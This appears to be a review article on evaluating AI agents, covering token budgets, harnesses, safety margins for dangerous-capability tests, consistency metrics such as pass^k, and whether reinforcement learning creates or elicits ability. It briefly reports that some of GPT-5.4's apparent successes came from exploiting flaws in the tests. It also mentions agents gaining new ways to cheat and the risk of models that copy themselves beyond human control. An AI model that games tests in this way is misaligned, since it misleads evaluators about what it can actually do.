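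UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the token budget from 1 million to 10 million raised performance on the programming tasks by about 25%. On the medical benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within the usual token budget. AISI attributes the difference to extra computation helping most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code.

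In AISI's cybersecurity tasks and METR's software tasks, a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs. In AISI's tests, every model that completed "The Last Ones", a 20-hour network attack, needed at least 30 million tokens. For the best current models, the 80% time horizon on AISI's narrower cyber tasks is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A sevenfold difference between two published horizons could therefore come entirely from the token limit.

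UK AISI adds that newer models gain more from extra tokens. They solve harder tasks, and more consistently, although they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. The trend in horizons over the past year is about 60% steeper when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Higher scores at large budgets don't always mean greater reliability. When the scaffold shows whether each submission is correct, a run ends at the first right answer, so the score is similar to pass@k. A user without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop. McFadyen and colleagues found that this feedback mattered most on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software issues, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions.

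How the harness manages context also affects performance. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness summarized earlier work. On a single day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation scored GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 at 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

OpenAI recommends choosing a harness based on the claim being tested. To measure the best a system can do, evaluators should use the strongest setup that a capable user could plausibly build. To compare two models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use the same harness or standard set of harnesses for both. By that rule, Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with other models' scores on the standard harness, while the 99.9% is better evidence of what the model can do with good support.

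### Separating a modification from the extra computation

When a new setup raises a score, the gain may come from better tools, clearer prompts, more tokens, more attempts or feedback on the answers. The evaluator may also have spent far more time tuning the new setup than the old one. The token budget is the easiest to overlook of the things a paired comparison has to hold equal.

The budget must include every model call, including those to advisers, raters and verifiers. METR's 2024 agent with the action-rating model used about twice as many tokens for the same number of steps.

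The old version should also be allowed to use as many tokens as the new one. Suppose an agent has p = 0.5 on every task and uses 1 million tokens per run. Adding a reviewer raises p to 0.7 but takes 3 million tokens. The old agent could try three times with the same 3 million. If a program can recognize a correct result, the old agent then succeeds 87.5% of the time, which is better than adding the reviewer. If nobody can check the result and the answer is a plain yes or no, a majority vote among three tries is right only half of the time, so adding the reviewer is better by 20 percentage points.

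Testing both versions at two budgets shows how the scaffold and the budget interact, as in this invented example.

| | 10 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold | 40% | 52% |
| New scaffold | 44% | 60% |

Switching from the old scaffold at 10 million tokens to the new one at 50 million produces a gain of 20 points. The larger budget alone adds 12 points and the new scaffold alone adds 4. The other 4 come from the new scaffold's better use of the extra tokens. An evaluator who tested both scaffolds only at 10 million tokens would see a 4-point gain and call the modification minor.

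McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. METR (2026) describes ability as a curve of score against expenditure, which can mean money, time or tokens. With curves for the original and modified agents, an evaluator can see how much higher the modified agent scores for the same money, or how much less it spends for the same score. The second comparison is often more useful for reliability, since a developer may already know what success rate the job requires.

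Even with equal budgets, a new tool may give the agent new ways to cheat. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, then at about 6 hours after discounting successes that exploited flaws in the tests. An evaluator who checks only one version's runs for cheating will bias the comparison.

### Safety margins and retesting

A model's score today may understate what people will do with it next month. In METR's (2024) example protocol, evaluators therefore add a safety margin, treating the model as somewhat more capable than its score indicates. The margin covers improvements the developer makes before the next evaluation and those outsiders could make if they stole the model's weights.

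Evaluators can build in a margin by making the test easier to pass. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a danger threshold as met if the model passed at least half of the tasks. This rule covers later gains in reliability well, since a task with p = 0.1 already counts as passed. It protects less against a new tool that makes previously impossible tasks possible. It also requires many runs per task, because an agent with p = 0.1 fails ten times in a row 35% of the time.

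It is unclear how large the margin should be. METR's scaffold work in 2024 added 8 points, and Starace's scaffolds differed by up to 28 points. Starace also cites an earlier comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a set of software issues with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. A margin based on METR's gain would have been much too narrow for that model. OpenAI advises evaluators to call the result a lower bound if scores are still rising at the largest budget tested.

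A margin protects only against the kinds of changes it was designed for, so evaluators have to check whether a new version still falls within it. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and operate beyond human control. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed, METR looked for important changes in the model's design, training incentives and tool access, found none, and measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It concluded that the model was a low-risk incremental improvement.

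Retesting only when a developer releases a new model would miss changes like the one UK AISI saw between two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. Rules that trigger tests based on training compute have a similar gap, because a wide range of people can afford fine-tuning and better scaffolds, as Davidson and colleagues point out. They suggest that developers also monitor how customers use and modify a model after release, and block risky enhancements.

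Guidance that the international network NAAIMES (2026) wrote for outside evaluators includes elicitation experiments as a step in running an evaluation. Repeating a full evaluation after every prompt change would be too expensive, particularly at 100 million tokens per run. AISI is working on ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs, and on finding "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve harder tasks.

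## Experiments on making agents more consistent

Evaluators mostly run elicitation studies to find out how high an agent's success rate can go. A few researchers have instead measured how consistently agents succeed, and some have tried to make agents more consistent. Several of their changes also gave the agent new information about the task, so the gains are not purely in consistency.

### Fifteen models compared

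The broadest evidence is observational and comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who compared existing models rather than modifying one. The results below are from the version they published at the 2026 ICML conference, in which they credit readers with finding a mistake in the consistency calculation of an earlier preprint.

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were 165 general-assistant questions from GAIA, many of which require web searches, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out another 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions and again under several kinds of disturbance.

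The researchers scored each agent on their four dimensions of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The consistency score averages how often the five runs end the same way, how similar their actions are, and how steady their costs are. Robustness is accuracy under a disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The disturbances were requests rewritten with typos and abbreviations, tool faults, and changes such as renamed data fields. Another model judged safety. The researchers left safety out of the overall score because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

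Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where it was also less closely related to accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier than the open web does. However, τ-bench has only 26 tasks, each worth almost four percentage points of accuracy, so the measured differences between individual models are rough estimates.

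Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in every run but in a different order. Most models scored near the maximum for handling faults and changed data formats, but scores differed more between models for handling rewording.

The fault test may have been too easy. According to the published pseudocode, the test software disrupts 20% of tool calls but retries each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. The agent would therefore see a failure in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of its calls.

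### Is the consistency score independent of accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy. Their main consistency metric, outcome consistency, gives each task the score

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the observed success rate, and averages the scores over tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the rest, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. If an agent goes from 14 to 19 correct refunds out of 20, the score for that task rises from 0.16 to 0.81.

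The score is equal to 1 − 4p(1 − p), and the average of p(1 − p) over tasks is pass@1 minus pass^2. With the true success probabilities, therefore,

outcome consistency = 1 − 4 × (pass@1 − pass^2).

Outcome consistency adds no information beyond pass@1 and pass^2. Estimates from only five runs are also somewhat too high. A task with a true success rate of 0.5 should score 0 but scores 0.2 on average.

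The metric depends on accuracy. An agent with p = 0.1 on every task scores 0.64. If it improves to p = 0.5, its score falls to zero, and at p = 0.9 the score returns to 0.64. In general, an agent with accuracy μ can't score below (2μ − 1)², so very weak and very strong agents both look consistent.

Real results also show that a weaker model can have higher outcome consistency. *Capable but Unreliable* (Wilson Lee, 2026) reports results for 22 models on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long office and software tasks, with three runs per task. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a pass@1 of 3.5% and solved no task in all three runs. Claude Opus 4.5 had a pass@1 of 43.5% and solved 30.6% of the tasks in all three. By the formula above, outcome consistency is 0.93 for Gemini and 0.76 for Claude. Gemini's is higher because it failed nearly every task in all three runs.

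This may help explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task. Smaller models probably also fail more tasks every time, which is the explanation the researchers give for models that were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

The predictability score also depends on accuracy. It is the Brier score, calculated here as one minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (0 or 1). An agent that succeeds half the time and always reports 50% confidence scores 0.75. One that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence scores 0.91, although neither agent's confidence helps distinguish its failed runs from its successful ones.

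Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is only one way to separate reliability from capability. They argue that the two become the same only near perfect accuracy, and that agents with equal accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. That is correct, but it justifies comparing agents of equal accuracy, not weak old models with strong new ones. The nearly flat trend on GAIA therefore doesn't show that newer agents are no better at repeating a success. Reporting pass@1 and pass^k together would test this more directly.

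### How well agents recognize their own failures

Consistency is more valuable to a user who can tell which tasks an agent will get right. To test whether agents can help with this, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task. The agent could see the full record of its run, so the test measured whether it could recognize a failure afterwards rather than predict one.

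Calibration is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the runs it rates at 80 succeed. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 50%.

Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only consistently underconfident model. On τ-bench, every agent was severely overconfident, although the newer Claude models were somewhat less so.

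Discrimination has improved less. On GAIA it has barely changed overall and has fallen in some of the most recent models. On τ-bench it has generally improved, but from a very low level. For most models there, keeping only the highest-confidence runs would give no higher accuracy than keeping runs at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check. The recent gains in calibration therefore help users estimate an agent's average success rate more than they help users decide which of its results to trust.

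### Turning off randomness

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tried to change consistency directly. Their agents operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. The researchers tested them on 361 everyday tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a system setting. One agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten.

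The researchers first tested whether the model's random choices caused the inconsistency. They made three small open models always choose the most likely next word and ran them on software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on server load. In another version, the agent wrote a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot and reused it in every run. Each cell of the table gives pass@1 followed by pass^3, in percent.

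| Model | Normal | Randomness off | Randomness off, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9 / 22.2 | 29.3 / 16.6 | 31.3 / 21.9 |
| OpenCUA | 22.6 / 12.5 | 25.9 / 18.0 | 26.2 / 18.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3 / 15.2 | 29.0 / 20.5 | 26.4 / 16.9 |

Turning off randomness helped two models and hurt the third. The runs still varied. If they had been identical, pass^3 would equal pass@1, but the two scores differ by 8 to 13 points. The remaining variation presumably comes from the computer, such as how quickly a window opens. For all three models, the headline score, pass@1, moved in the same direction as pass^3, so it would have shown the change.

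Fixing the plan added little for OpenCUA and only reversed most of the decline for Qwen. The reported results for UI-TARS are inconsistent. The paper reports a net gain of 14 tasks solved in all three runs compared with normal sampling, but the rise in pass^3 from 15.2% to 16.9% corresponds to only about six tasks.

The researchers also made small changes to the computer in two of the three runs, such as changing the wallpaper, cursor size and time zone. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass@1 fell from 70.2% to 67.5% and its pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's scores fell by 1.5 and 3.8 points, which was not statistically significant, and Kimi K2.5's hardly changed. This tests robustness rather than consistency in the narrow sense, because the runs no longer start from the same conditions.

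### Clearer instructions, feedback and plans from earlier runs

The other experiments used three stronger models. The table again gives pass@1 followed by pass^3, in percent.

| Setup | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 57.6 / 45.4 | 70.2 / 61.2 | 50.8 / 35.7 |
| Clarified instructions | 68.1 / 57.6 | 73.1 / 67.3 | 55.5 / 38.2 |
| Original, with retries after a "failed" message | 64.5 / 55.7 | 73.2 / 66.8 | 62.3 / 49.6 |
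| Original, with retries after specific feedback | 73.0 / 63.2 | 77.4 / 70.6 | 72.7 / 63.4 |
| Clarified, with a plan from earlier runs | 71.0 / 61.8 | 71.3 / 63.2 | 56.7 / 43.5 |
| Clarified, with a refined plan | 72.5 / 65.1 | 73.0 / 66.2 | 56.3 / 42.4 |

To clarify the instructions, the researchers had GPT-5 read the code that grades each task and add any requirements that the instruction left out. They then corrected 25 instructions by hand because GPT-5's changes had made the task impossible or given away the answer.

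Some of the resulting gains have little to do with consistency. One task asked for the addresses of five self-service machines, but faulty marking code accepted only three. After the instruction was rewritten to ask for three, the agents went from succeeding in none of their three runs to succeeding in all three. They had failed consistently before, and the new instruction gave them a fact they couldn't have known.

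In the retry experiments, an agent that failed could try up to five more times, and all its attempts together counted as one run. In one version, it was told only that it had failed. In the other, a model playing the user also explained what was wrong, based on what the marking code checked for. When Claude changed the wrong setting for dimming the screen, for example, the feedback named the correct setting and the value it needed. Specific feedback produced the highest pass@1 for all three models, but it also gave them the most information about the answer. Even telling an agent only that it failed requires a correct verdict, which users often don't have.

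GPT-5 did better with one attempt at a clarified instruction than with repeated attempts at the original. One likely reason is that an agent that misunderstands a request often misunderstands it again. Kimi gained more from retrying the original instruction, which suggests that more of its failures were slips that another attempt could fix.

For the last two rows, a model compared successful and failed runs of each task and wrote advice for the next runs of the same task. It was given the true outcome of each run. The fixed plans in the previous experiment were written by the agent from the instruction and the first screenshot, whereas plans from earlier runs give it new information. Plans from earlier runs could help a company that gives an agent the same job every month, but not someone who gives it a job for the first time.

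Kimi's first plan is the clearest case of a gain that pass@1 alone would not have shown. Pass@1 rose by only 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant in the researchers' test of success counts. Pass^3 rose by 5.3 points, a statistically significant net gain of 19 tasks solved in all three runs. Clarifying the instructions significantly raised Kimi's average success rate, but not the number of tasks it solved in all three runs.

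In most of the other comparisons, both scores moved in the same direction and pass^3 moved further. That alone doesn't show that a change acts mainly on consistency, because an ordinary improvement on tasks that an agent usually solves would produce the same pattern. When p rises slightly on a task, pass^3 rises by about 3p² times as much, which is a larger rise whenever p is above 0.58.

Claude did worse with its first plan, and the number of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 15. The researchers suggest that the advice was incomplete, because Claude often works by writing code and the resulting changes are hard to see in screenshots. But under their procedure, tasks that Claude had already solved in all three runs got no advice, so a bad plan can't have caused Claude to fail any of them. It could, however, have kept Claude from solving other tasks in all three runs. Chance probably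 also contributed to the drop.

### Departures from the usual tools

Lee looked for the cause of inconsistency in existing runs. The Toolathlon data contain 2,286 model-task pairs with three runs each. The model succeeded every time in 286 pairs (12.5%), once or twice in 515 (22.5%), and never in 1,485 (65.0%). Lee interprets the second group as failures of reliability and the third as failures of capability. Three runs are too few to separate the two cleanly, since a model with a 30% chance of success on a task fails all three runs 34% of the time.

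For each task, Lee defined the usual tools as those that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. A run's adherence is the number of usual tools it used, divided by the number of different tools in the run and the usual set combined. In one task, for example, the usual tools fetch data, write a file and mark the task as finished. A run that used all three plus a web-page reader would score 3/4, and one that used only the data fetcher and the web-page reader would score 1/4. The measure ignores the order of the tools and how often the agent used each one.

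Lee then compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, which rules out differences in the model or the task as explanations. The comparison covered the 488 "sometimes" pairs with enough successful runs by other model families. Adherence averaged 0.060 higher in the successful runs (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). In a statistical model, a difference of that size was associated with a success rate 5.3 percentage points higher. After a call to an unusual tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be to an unusual tool as well.

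Lee concludes that departing from the usual tools causes failure. This conclusion depends on the randomness in each run being exogenous, meaning unrelated to anything else that affects the run's chance of success. That is plausible for the model's random choice of words. As support, Lee found that runs starting with a less common first tool succeeded about as often as they failed.

But exogenous randomness doesn't show that unusual tools cause failures. If a model happens to misread a file, the mistake could both spoil the answer and lead the model to try unusual tools. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved difference between runs could affect both the choice of tools and the answer.

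Failure can also lower adherence directly. An agent that gets stuck may never write the file or declare the task finished, so it misses two of the usual tools. The timing fits this explanation. The gap in adherence was 0.012 halfway through the runs, not statistically distinguishable from zero, then 0.015 at three-quarters and 0.039 at the end. Lee interprets the growing gap as gradual drift, but it could also appear if failed runs skipped the final steps.

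The paper's abstract says that monitoring runs and restarting those that drift "lifts success rates by +8.8 percentage points", but nobody has tested this. Lee calculated the figure from the statistical model, assuming that a monitor restarts the third of runs with the lowest adherence at the three-quarter mark. The success rate of those runs would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%.

The calculation also assumes that restarted runs follow the usual tools as closely as successful runs do. A plain restart would only give the model another ordinary attempt, which succeeds about 49% of the time across the "sometimes" pairs. Roughly half of the predicted gain would therefore require steering the agent as well as restarting it. The monitor would need successful runs of the same task by other models, which is again new information, and a way to detect when a run was three-quarters complete.

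Even if the estimate is right, an improvement of 8.8 points on a third of the runs in 22.5% of the pairs would raise pass@1 on the whole benchmark by only about 0.7 points. Lee gives no estimate for pass^3. To test the causal claim, Lee proposes copying a run once it has begun to drift, letting one copy continue and steering the other back towards the usual tools.

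## Telling more reliable from more able

Some of these changes gave agents facts they had lacked, so part of the gain may come from tasks the agents couldn't do before. Repeated runs can separate this kind of gain from a gain in reliability. Suppose an agent always solves 40 of 100 tasks, solves another 30 half of the time, and never solves the other 30. Its pass@1 is 55%. A developer builds two new versions. The steadier version raises p, the chance of solving a given task, from 0.5 to 0.8 on the 30 tasks that the original solves half of the time. The broader version raises p from 0 to 0.5 on 18 of the tasks that the original never solves.

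| | Original | Steadier version | Broader version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 55.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Pass@10 (at least one success in ten runs) | 70.0% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| Pass^5 (five successes in five runs) | 40.9% | 49.8% | 41.5% |

Pass@1 doesn't distinguish the steadier version from the broader one, but pass@10 rises only for the broader version, and pass^5 rises noticeably only for the steadier one. Even running each task just twice gives some indication of the difference. The two runs have different outcomes on 15% of tasks for the original agent, about 10% for the steadier version, and 24% for the broader one.

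Modifications usually make a system somewhat more reliable and somewhat more able. The common test is to compare pass@k for the old and new versions as k grows. If the new version leads at k = 1 but the lead disappears at large k, the change mostly made success more frequent on tasks the old version could already solve. Researchers have debated this test mainly for RLVR, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check.

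### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The debate took shape in April 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RLVR only makes known solutions more likely. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, each with a version trained with RLVR. Both versions got the same prompts, without worked examples, and answered each problem up to hundreds of times. The problems covered mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

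The trained models were clearly better at k = 1, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level science and maths problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine points at k = 128. On a set of competition problems, one trained model began almost 30 points ahead but ended up behind.

Yue and colleagues also found that the original models assigned a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more often and doesn't teach it new ones. They think distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, can add new ways of reasoning.

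Their result is less favorable to RLVR than the example, in which the steadier version kept its pass@10. If pass@k falls at large k, correct solutions to some problems must have become rarer. Training had made the models more reliable on many problems but less likely to solve some others even once.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026), Yuan, Chen and colleagues looked at individual problems instead of the average. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 competition problems, going through the whole set 20 times. They then tested it on 976 other problems, with 256 attempts at each. The original model had never solved 265 of those problems.

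After two passes through the training set, the model solved 70 of those 265 problems at least once. After 20 passes it solved only 38 of them, and it failed 152 problems that the original had solved. The average therefore fell even though the trained model solved some problems that the original had not. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a falling pass@256 doesn't prove that training added nothing.

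That conclusion is logically right, but the count of 38 is weak evidence that training added something. An unchanged model would also solve some of the 265 problems given another 256 attempts. In the paper's main results, doubling the original model's attempts from 128 to 256 added about 38 problems across the three test sets, and each further doubling probably adds somewhat fewer. The final 38 is therefore close to what luck alone would produce. The 70 after two passes is well above that level. Luck should produce about as many losses as gains, so the 152 losses are well above it too.

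Yuan and colleagues account for luck with an exact test. If training hadn't changed the success probability, each correct answer would be equally likely to appear before or after it. A single correct answer would then have a 50% chance of appearing after training, and five would have about a 3% chance of all appearing after it. Of the 38 gained problems, 17 had at least two correct answers and only three had five or more. Of the 152 lost problems, 32 had five or more correct answers before training. Some gains may well be real, but the evidence for the losses is much stronger.

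The number of "unsolvable" problems also depends on how answers are marked. The counts behind the 265 imply that the original model could solve 71% of the problems in OlympiadBench, one of the three test sets. The figure in the paper's main results is 78.5%, probably because the marking there accepts a correct answer in any box the model draws around a result, not only where the marking program expects it.

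### Why pass@k falls during training

In RLVR, the model usually makes eight attempts at each training problem and learns from the differences between good and bad ones. Yuan and colleagues point out that if one attempt in eight succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256. It still narrows the range of solutions the model tries, including on other problems.

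Their results fit this account. Averaged over Minerva and OlympiadBench, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training set, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The 15 additional passes would seem to have had almost no effect if only pass@1 were measured.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) gives a more detailed explanation, based on problems that the original model rarely solves. GRPO, a common training method, scores each attempt at a problem against the others in its group. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time, and those failures provide no training signal. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the model. The rare solution can disappear before it has come up often enough for GRPO to reinforce it.

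Zhou trained another Qwen model three times with different random seeds. On a test set of olympiad problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1% on average, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. On problems where the original model had p below 0.1 but a fair chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, pass@256 fell by 39 points. The size of this loss is uncertain, because the paper reports 654 lost problems of this kind in one place and only 201 lost problems of all kinds in another.

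A simple change to the training avoided the loss. When the original model failed all eight trial attempts at a problem, Zhou stopped training on that problem and instead penalized the model for drifting from its original behaviour. Pass@1 then reached 29.0% and pass@256 reached 73.0%, both higher than with ordinary training. In a single run, stopping ordinary training after 300 of 1,000 steps gave the same pass@1 as the full 1,000 steps, 25.0%, with a pass@256 of 70.2%. As in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the later training reduced coverage and barely improved pass@1.

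Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that such losses follow from how probability works. In Liu's mathematical model, a language model picks one of several strategies for each problem, and training shifts probability towards the strategies that succeed most often overall. Suppose one strategy always solves the same 70 of 100 problems, another always solves 10 of the others, and the original model uses each half of the time. Its pass@1 is 40% and its pass@10 is 80%. If training makes the model use the first strategy 99% of the time, pass@1 rises to 69% and pass@10 falls to 71%.

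Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, every gain in pass@1 makes at least one problem less likely to be solved. The pass@k curves from before and after training are certain to cross if the hardest problems depend on strategies that do worse than average elsewhere, because training then takes probability away from those strategies. Without that condition, some problems can become less likely to be solved while the trained model's pass@k stays higher at every k.

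The title claims that every pass@1 gain brings a loss elsewhere, which is more than the theorems establish. By Liu's own analysis, a strategy that is at least as good as the others on every problem can replace them without any loss. The analysis also fixes the list of strategies from the start, so it can't represent training that creates a new one. The conclusion that RLVR can't extend the range of problems a model can solve is therefore partly an assumption. Liu ran no training experiments and relied mainly on Zhou's published curves, where the original model's lead at k = 256 is 0.8 points, about the size of the variation between training runs.

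The two training studies suggest that the loss of coverage is common but avoidable. Yuan and colleagues' method concentrates training on problems with few or no successes. It raised pass@1 on OlympiadBench from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 unchanged at 78.5%. On 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems from a single training run.

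### Is pass@k a measure of ability?

The argument about RLVR assumes that a model "can" solve a problem if it succeeds at least once in k attempts. But the model could have guessed the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Models guess better than that, because they can often rule out most of the range. If RLVR makes a model guess less and reason more, pass@k at large k may fall without any loss of real ability.

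Yue and colleagues therefore included programming problems, which blind guesses almost never solve. They found the same crossover, so guessing can't be the whole explanation.

Another objection is that the test has no natural limit on the number of attempts. A language model gives almost every text some probability. Even a program that picks each of 100 tokens at random from a list of 100,000 has a 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰ chance of writing a particular 100-token solution. With enough attempts, any agent would solve every task that consists of writing text, and every improvement would count as a gain in reliability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their original models succeed within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run.

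Sampling settings can determine whether a solution's probability is zero. All three groups who ran these experiments drew each token only from the most likely candidates that together make up 95% of the probability. A solution that needs a token from the other 5% can never appear under this setting, although the same model would sometimes write it under a different one. The setting may also affect a trained model more than the original, because training usually makes the most likely tokens even more likely. Zhou expects that more random sampling would not bring back a solution whose probability had fallen close to zero, but has not tested this.

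A model's pass@k before training also doesn't limit what it can do afterwards. Yue and colleagues treat the original model's pass@256 as a rough upper bound on what RLVR can achieve at pass@1. But a group of problems with p = 0.001 has a pass@256 of only 23%, and it is mathematically possible for training to raise p to 0.9 on all of them. On MATH500, an easier test set, Zhou's trained model reached 97.2%, slightly above the original model's pass@256 of 96.2%.

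The old success rate is also a poor guide to which problems will improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) studied 18 versions that several research groups had trained from two small models. It looked at problems that the original model solved at least once but in less than about 10% of attempts. Mostly the same problems improved across separately trained versions of the same model, but the correlation between the original success rate and the gain was only 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other. Duan estimates that a perfect predictor could reach about 0.9.

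Another trained version of the same model usually predicted the gains better than anything Duan could measure in the original model. This suggests that a model has some stable property that makes certain problems easy to fix, and that p doesn't capture it well. A problem solved in 20 of 256 attempts is only slightly more promising than one solved in 2. The study leaves out problems that the original model never solved, so it can't settle whether RLVR lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

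Some gains come from better answer formatting, which has little to do with ability or reliability in the usual sense. One of Duan's models improved partly because it finished with an answer in the required box, which the original model often failed to do. Yuan and colleagues likewise attribute some of the early gains in RLVR to better presentation of answers.

Task length matters as well, because an agent that only becomes more reliable at each step of a long task can appear to have gained a new ability. Suppose an agent completes each step of a 1,000-step task with probability 0.99, and any error ruins the task. It succeeds about once in 23,000 runs, so an evaluator with a budget of 100 runs would almost certainly conclude that the agent can't do it. If a modification raises the success rate per step to 0.999, the agent completes the task 37% of the time.

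### Checking the reasoning, fixing a budget, requiring a minimum rate

The most direct way to check for lucky guesses is to read the solutions. Yue and colleagues did this for school maths problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The original and trained models each had 25 such problems. The original model gave at least one soundly reasoned solution to 24 of them, and the trained model did so for 23. Among the hardest AIME problems that each model solved and whose solutions the researchers could judge clearly, they found sound reasoning for five of six for the original model and four of six for the trained model.

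Guessing was therefore rare on the school problems and more common on the competition ones, although six problems are too few to say how common. Someone has to read every solution carefully, which limits the method to small samples. The method also requires deciding how many gaps a solution can have and still count as sound.

Fixing k in advance solves the problem of having no stopping point. A user who can check results and make ten attempts cares about pass@10, not about what would happen on attempt 5,000. As with token budgets, both versions must get the same number of attempts, including any that a scaffold makes internally. Otherwise, a scaffold that tries each task ten times with a perfect checker would seem to have a new ability. On a task with p = 0.01, it would raise the chance of at least one success in ten runs from 10% to 63%.

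A stricter test counts a task as within an agent's ability only if p is at least some minimum, such as 5%. The share of tasks that meet this minimum is one point on the reliability curve. A 5% minimum excludes most lucky guesses on questions with many possible answers, but on a multiple-choice question with four options the minimum has to be well above 25%. Deciding which tasks meet the minimum also takes many runs, since ruling out a success rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence takes 59 consecutive failures.

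A minimum rate also leaves open where to draw the line. With a minimum of 5%, an agent gains an ability if its p on a task rises from 4% to 6%, but only becomes more reliable if p rises from 6% to 90%. Most users would consider the larger change more important. A minimum of 1% or 20% would be as defensible and would classify the same changes differently.

### Eliciting an ability and creating one

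*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) makes this dependence part of its definitions. It defines a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours the model can produce in practice with limited resources. A change elicits an ability if it makes behaviours in that set more likely, and creates one if it adds behaviours to the set. Which behaviours are accessible depends on the model, the sampling method, how evaluators mark results and the computing budget.

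| Situation before the change | What would help | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|
| The model usually succeeds in ordinary use | Training on good examples | Elicitation |
| The model succeeds only occasionally, in many attempts | Rewarding or selecting the rare successes | Elicitation |
| Success needs a series of unlikely steps that ordinary attempts rarely complete | Search, feedback on each step, or tools | Creation |
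| No attempt can reach the solution | New information, new tools or more basic training | Creation |

By this account, the kind of training doesn't determine whether it elicits an ability or creates one. Reinforcement learning elicits an existing ability if it only rewards solutions the model already finds occasionally, but it can help to create one if search or outside feedback leads the model to solutions it wouldn't otherwise reach. Ordinary training on examples can also create abilities if the examples come from a stronger model. Li and Liu recommend testing whether reinforcement learning had a distinct effect by comparing it with training on the model's own successful answers, because a comparison with weak examples would mix the effect of the method with that of the data.

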